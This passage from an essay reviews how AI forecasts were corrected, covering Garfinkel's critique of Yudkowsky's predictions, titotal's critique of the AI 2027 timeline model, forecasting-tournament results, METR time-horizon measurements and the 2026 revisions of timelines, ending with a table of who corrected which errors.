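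*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects these and other examples. Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers who trusted Yudkowsky were more frightened than the arguments justified. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits of percent, which he called extremely high.

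In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insights and little computing power to create an AI. It could rewrite its own code and would soon transform the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data, and modern AI has needed enormous amounts of both. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that Garfinkel considers a dead end.

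Garfinkel admitted that he chose failures on purpose and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. His list is therefore limited evidence of how well Yudkowsky forecasts, since five bad predictions would suggest a poor forecaster if he had made ten in total, but not if he had made a hundred.

One AI safety researcher downvoted the post, arguing that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry" and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. The researcher also thought it counted in Yudkowsky's favor that effective altruists had moved strongly toward his views. That is weak evidence if they moved partly because they trusted him. Garfinkel replied that a person can be an unusually good source of ideas without being unusually good at estimating probabilities.

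Another commenter explained why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an engineered pandemic helps in only one in 10,000 possible futures. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the pandemic helps in more than half of them. A funder who believed the 99.99% figure would spend almost nothing on pandemics.

The researcher who had downvoted the post replied that readers could adjust for someone's overconfidence instead of listening to them less. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else in the field is 10% sure. A reader could halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, for a result of 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%. That is about twice the 10% the reader would get by ignoring him, and the researcher thought a factor of two would seldom change a decision about a grant.

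People argued about Garfinkel's method rather than his motives, so he got a hearing. But he wrote 12 years after the 2010 date in Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast had passed. Yudkowsky had long since disowned everything he wrote before 2003, though Garfinkel found that he mostly blamed himself for neglecting alignment, not for being too sure about dates. The forecast's failure had not corrected the habit of overconfidence that Garfinkel thought was behind it.

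### Three hundred lines of code

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the writers. They supported the scenario with a model of the "time horizon" of AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes successfully half the time.

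That June, titotal (2025) criticized the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, claims no expertise in AI, but the model had only about 300 lines of code. Much of the critique concerned the assumption that the time horizon might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

That assumption can determine the result almost by itself. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 6, 5.4, 4.86 months and so on, and any number of them add up to less than 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within five years, whether it starts at a minute or a week. If every doubling took six months, it would grow about 1,000-fold in the same period.

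Other people had examined the code and found fewer problems. *The practical value of flawed models* says its writer had found the superexponential curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but had missed several other problems that titotal found.

Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it came out, and titotal described the forecasters as open to criticism, helpful and kind. On June 8, about two months after the scenario appeared, they released a new version of the model. In titotal's opinion, it dealt with some of the objections, but most still stood. One reason the forecasters gave for publishing an imperfect model was that critics like titotal could then examine it.

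EA Forum members gave titotal's critique 286 points. The main complaint about its tone concerned the word "bad" in the title. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thanked titotal for the substance but said the word could have been left out. In the comments, someone who had helped make decisions about *AI 2027* said that the scenario had done nothing so crude. In this case the critic had used the dismissive word, and people spent time discussing it that they could have spent on the curve.

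Some of the disagreement faded over the next year. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the forecasters wrote that their time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said that nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, and that people strongly disagreed about whether growth should be superexponential. The second weakness is close to the central objection titotal had raised 14 months earlier. They added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue.

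Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 24 months away would take about 37 months. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75% as more data came in.

By early 2026 the scenario looked too fast, and its writers had said so publicly. But in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. By November, as described below, the whole team expected AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

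If they are right this time, the model's date will be roughly correct even though titotal's criticism of the model was also correct, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But a community that judged its critics only by results would decide that titotal had been wrong, and might not read the next critique.

### Forecasters who expected too little

Many people who doubted that AI would advance quickly made larger errors in the other direction. Some of the best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting short-term events.

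By mid-2025 the institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
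| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favors the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four were independent, together they would favor it by about 65 to 1. But all four were due to language models, so the institute's results are closer to repeated measurements of one surprise than to four separate pieces of evidence.

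The experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts may have been closer on AI partly because they expected technology in general to improve quickly. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and members of both groups typically did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

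The people who corrected the superforecasters were sympathetic to them. The institute had recruited them, and it published their failures beside their successes.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised mathematicians and AI researchers too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. The median respondent expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus dismissed a forecast that proved correct, much as critics of the word "denier"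 fear that people who use it dismiss correct doubts.

Trusted members of the AI risk community, like skeptics, underestimated AI progress. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by the following September. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, while heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

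Ajeya Cotra, one of the forecasters the community defers to most, corrected her own forecast. On January 14, 2026, she guessed that the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published on March 5, she reported that a newer model had already reached about 12 hours and called her forecast much too conservative.

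The 12-hour figure had a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR, which measures time horizons and now employs Cotra, had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Later in the year, METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks. That is close to Cotra's January guess, so the correction may itself need revising, though the change of tasks makes the two figures hard to compare.

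Members have also admitted expecting faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonable arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August of that year. It didn't, and Greenblatt wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without any very large jumps. The post got 170 points on LessWrong, so at least in this case, members approved when one of them said that AI was advancing more slowly than some had feared.

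### How fast the time horizon grows

The community now most often checks forecasts against METR's measurements. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one.

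In March 2025, the time horizon was about an hour. A forecaster who trusted the older rate then would have expected it to reach about seven hours by November 2026, but the best public models reached up to 27 hours, on harder tasks. METR tests each new model and publishes the result, which exposed the error without anyone having to win an argument.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measure may have exaggerated earlier progress for this reason, but that can't explain the recent speed, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

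Technology writer Ramez Naam raised a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. If this is right, a system predicted to complete a 33-hour task could complete only a one-hour task inside OpenAI.

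A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If time horizons at 80% success also double every 3.6 months, five doublings take 18 months, so forecasts based on METR's trend would be about a year and a half too early even if the gap stayed the same. Naam says the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. This is a current example of an outsider using data that forecasters can check to tell them their dates are too early. It is too soon to know whether he is right or how much the forecasters will change their dates.

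### One report, many revisions

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of three months of work inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speedup.

Five days later, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive on the team, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. He had also given a 50% chance that an AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now everyone on the team expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They listed possible reasons for their model's failure, without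 settling on one, and invited readers to correct any new mistakes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. For a year and a half he had argued that AI systems were much less useful than they seemed because they lacked basic learning abilities. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

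Patel gives several reasons. He had spent three months debating the question, on and off the podcast. METR's report and the companies' own figures suggested that AI was already speeding up research. At OpenAI, for example, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of AI use a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. But progress in mathematics seems to have impressed him most. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from a high school competition, and two years later it was solving problems that leading mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

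He thinks AI research suits these systems even better. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and Patel accepts that AI has shown little sign of inventing important ones. But AI companies mainly want to know whether a change improves a model, and they can often find out by testing it. A system that keeps combining known ideas and tests every combination could achieve a great deal without deep new theory.

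Eleven days later he published *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), in which he called many of his critics' points "quite interesting and compelling". He first answered a reader named Jim, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job. Patel joked that this was debatable, then agreed that current systems can't automate all office work. He may have found it easier to take the skeptics seriously because he had recently been more skeptical himself.

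Many of these revisions, which look like a community correcting itself quickly, depend on the same source. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the forecasts that people reconsidered in response to METR's report, and notes that there were still many skeptics. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check this evidence, so they have to defer to METR, and if METR has misread it, many forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

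The evidence hasn't settled the date, either. In a November debate described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel had expected more disagreement, but both agreed that even a 20% chance was reason enough for society to make a plan.

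The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates than the AI Futures team in the institute's June 2026 update. In April and May, the panel answered a question about when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The AI Futures team gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The questions differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a gap of about 20 years. Some panelists may have changed their forecasts since the spring.

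### What events haven't tested

All of these corrections concern what AI can do or how fast it is improving. None of them shows whether AI will kill everyone.

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed most about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and with money offered for persuading others.

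Some participants blamed the format, in which they wrote comments instead of talking, waited a week or more for replies, and hardly knew their mostly anonymous teammates. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

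The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project that gave 22 people who disagreed about the danger a better chance to understand each other. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups stayed close to their starting estimates. They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow the gap, but they expected one of the best to narrow it by only about one percentage point.

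The institute had invited both sides and asked them to cooperate, but their estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by a factor of more than 150. This is evidence against blaming labels for the disagreement. Courtesy may help people find a wrong release date, but it was not enough to resolve this dispute.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress don't show whether their estimates of long-term risk were wrong either. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and how much long-term risk they expected. A forecaster can be wrong about how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and right about whether it will cause extinction, or the reverse. Kokotajlo and Erdil argued about how much it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem nice, a question that a test of mathematical ability can't answer.

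The extinction figures may not be stable enough to correct. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds (1 in 20 million) instead of percentages (5%). An employee of the institute expected that the format would sway experts and superforecasters less, because they had thought more about the question or were more used to probabilities, but had no measurement to show it.

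Some newer estimates can be at least partly tested. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recently gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If that year passes without it, the result will favor a 1% estimate over his by about 1.5 to 1. That is modest evidence, though still more than a safe year provides about a small chance of extinction this century. Christiano also gave a 50% chance that things will end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can, an estimate that will go untested if they slow down.

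### Who did the correcting

The table leaves out the extinction estimates, since nobody has shown any of them to be wrong.

| Estimate | Error | Who or what exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010 (1999) | Too early | The calendar, then Garfinkel, an insider | 11 years, then 12 more |
| *AI 2027*'s timeline model (2025) | Weakly supported growth curve | titotal, a friendly critic without AI expertise | About 2 months for a partial fix, 16 for the forecasters to list weaknesses |
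| *AI 2027*'s pace for 2025 | Too fast | Events, graded by Lifland and Kokotajlo | 10 months |
| Superforecasters on AI progress (2022) | Too slow | Events, graded by the Forecasting Research Institute | About 3 years |
| AI researchers on open mathematics problems (2024) | Too slow | Events, noted by Todd, an insider | 21 months |
| 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | Probably too slow | A new model, noted by Cotra herself | 7 weeks |
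| AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 | Apparently too slow | METR, which worked inside Anthropic | Under 3 months |

Most of the corrections came from events, and friendly insiders usually wrote them up. Excluding the much older nanotechnology case, the estimates that were too early don't seem to have lasted longer than the others, but a handful of cases can't rule out a difference. Errors in the two directions also come to light differently. When AI does something decades ahead of a forecast, everyone learns at once how wrong the forecast was, but if a predicted date passes quietly, forecasters learn only that it was too early and can move it back a year at a time.

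titotal's case is the most useful one for judging labels, because it didn't depend on waiting. titotal read the model and found problems in it while its main date was still two years away. For estimates of extinction, this is the only kind of correction that can come in time. It worked because the forecasters had published their code and were willing to talk to someone who called it "bad".

None of the people who corrected the estimates appears to have been an outcast, so the table offers little evidence about what would have happened if someone known as a denier had presented titotal's evidence. It does give a reason not to call people deniers for underestimating AI. Rosenberg and Mounk were right that AI hadn't stalled, but Cotra and Todd would also be deniers if expecting too little of AI were a sign of denial.

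### Errors missing from the table

Everyone in the table either made a forecast specific enough to be proved wrong or published something that others could inspect. The table omits vague estimates and mistakes that somebody noticed but kept quiet about. Like the climate cases, it can't show how many errors people missed.

Biologists use a method for counting fish that can also estimate how many errors in a timeline model are still unfound. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. For a timeline model, two reviewers could look for errors separately. Suppose the first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors on the first list, so their 10 errors are probably about half of all the errors in the model, which would make the total about 20. Together the reviewers have found 16 different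 errors, which leaves about four.

The method assumes that the two reviewers spot errors independently. Two members of the same community are likely to share assumptions and miss the same errors, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. Ruth's colleagues would get a better estimate if the second reviewer thought their whole approach was mistaken, provided such a person is still willing to help them.
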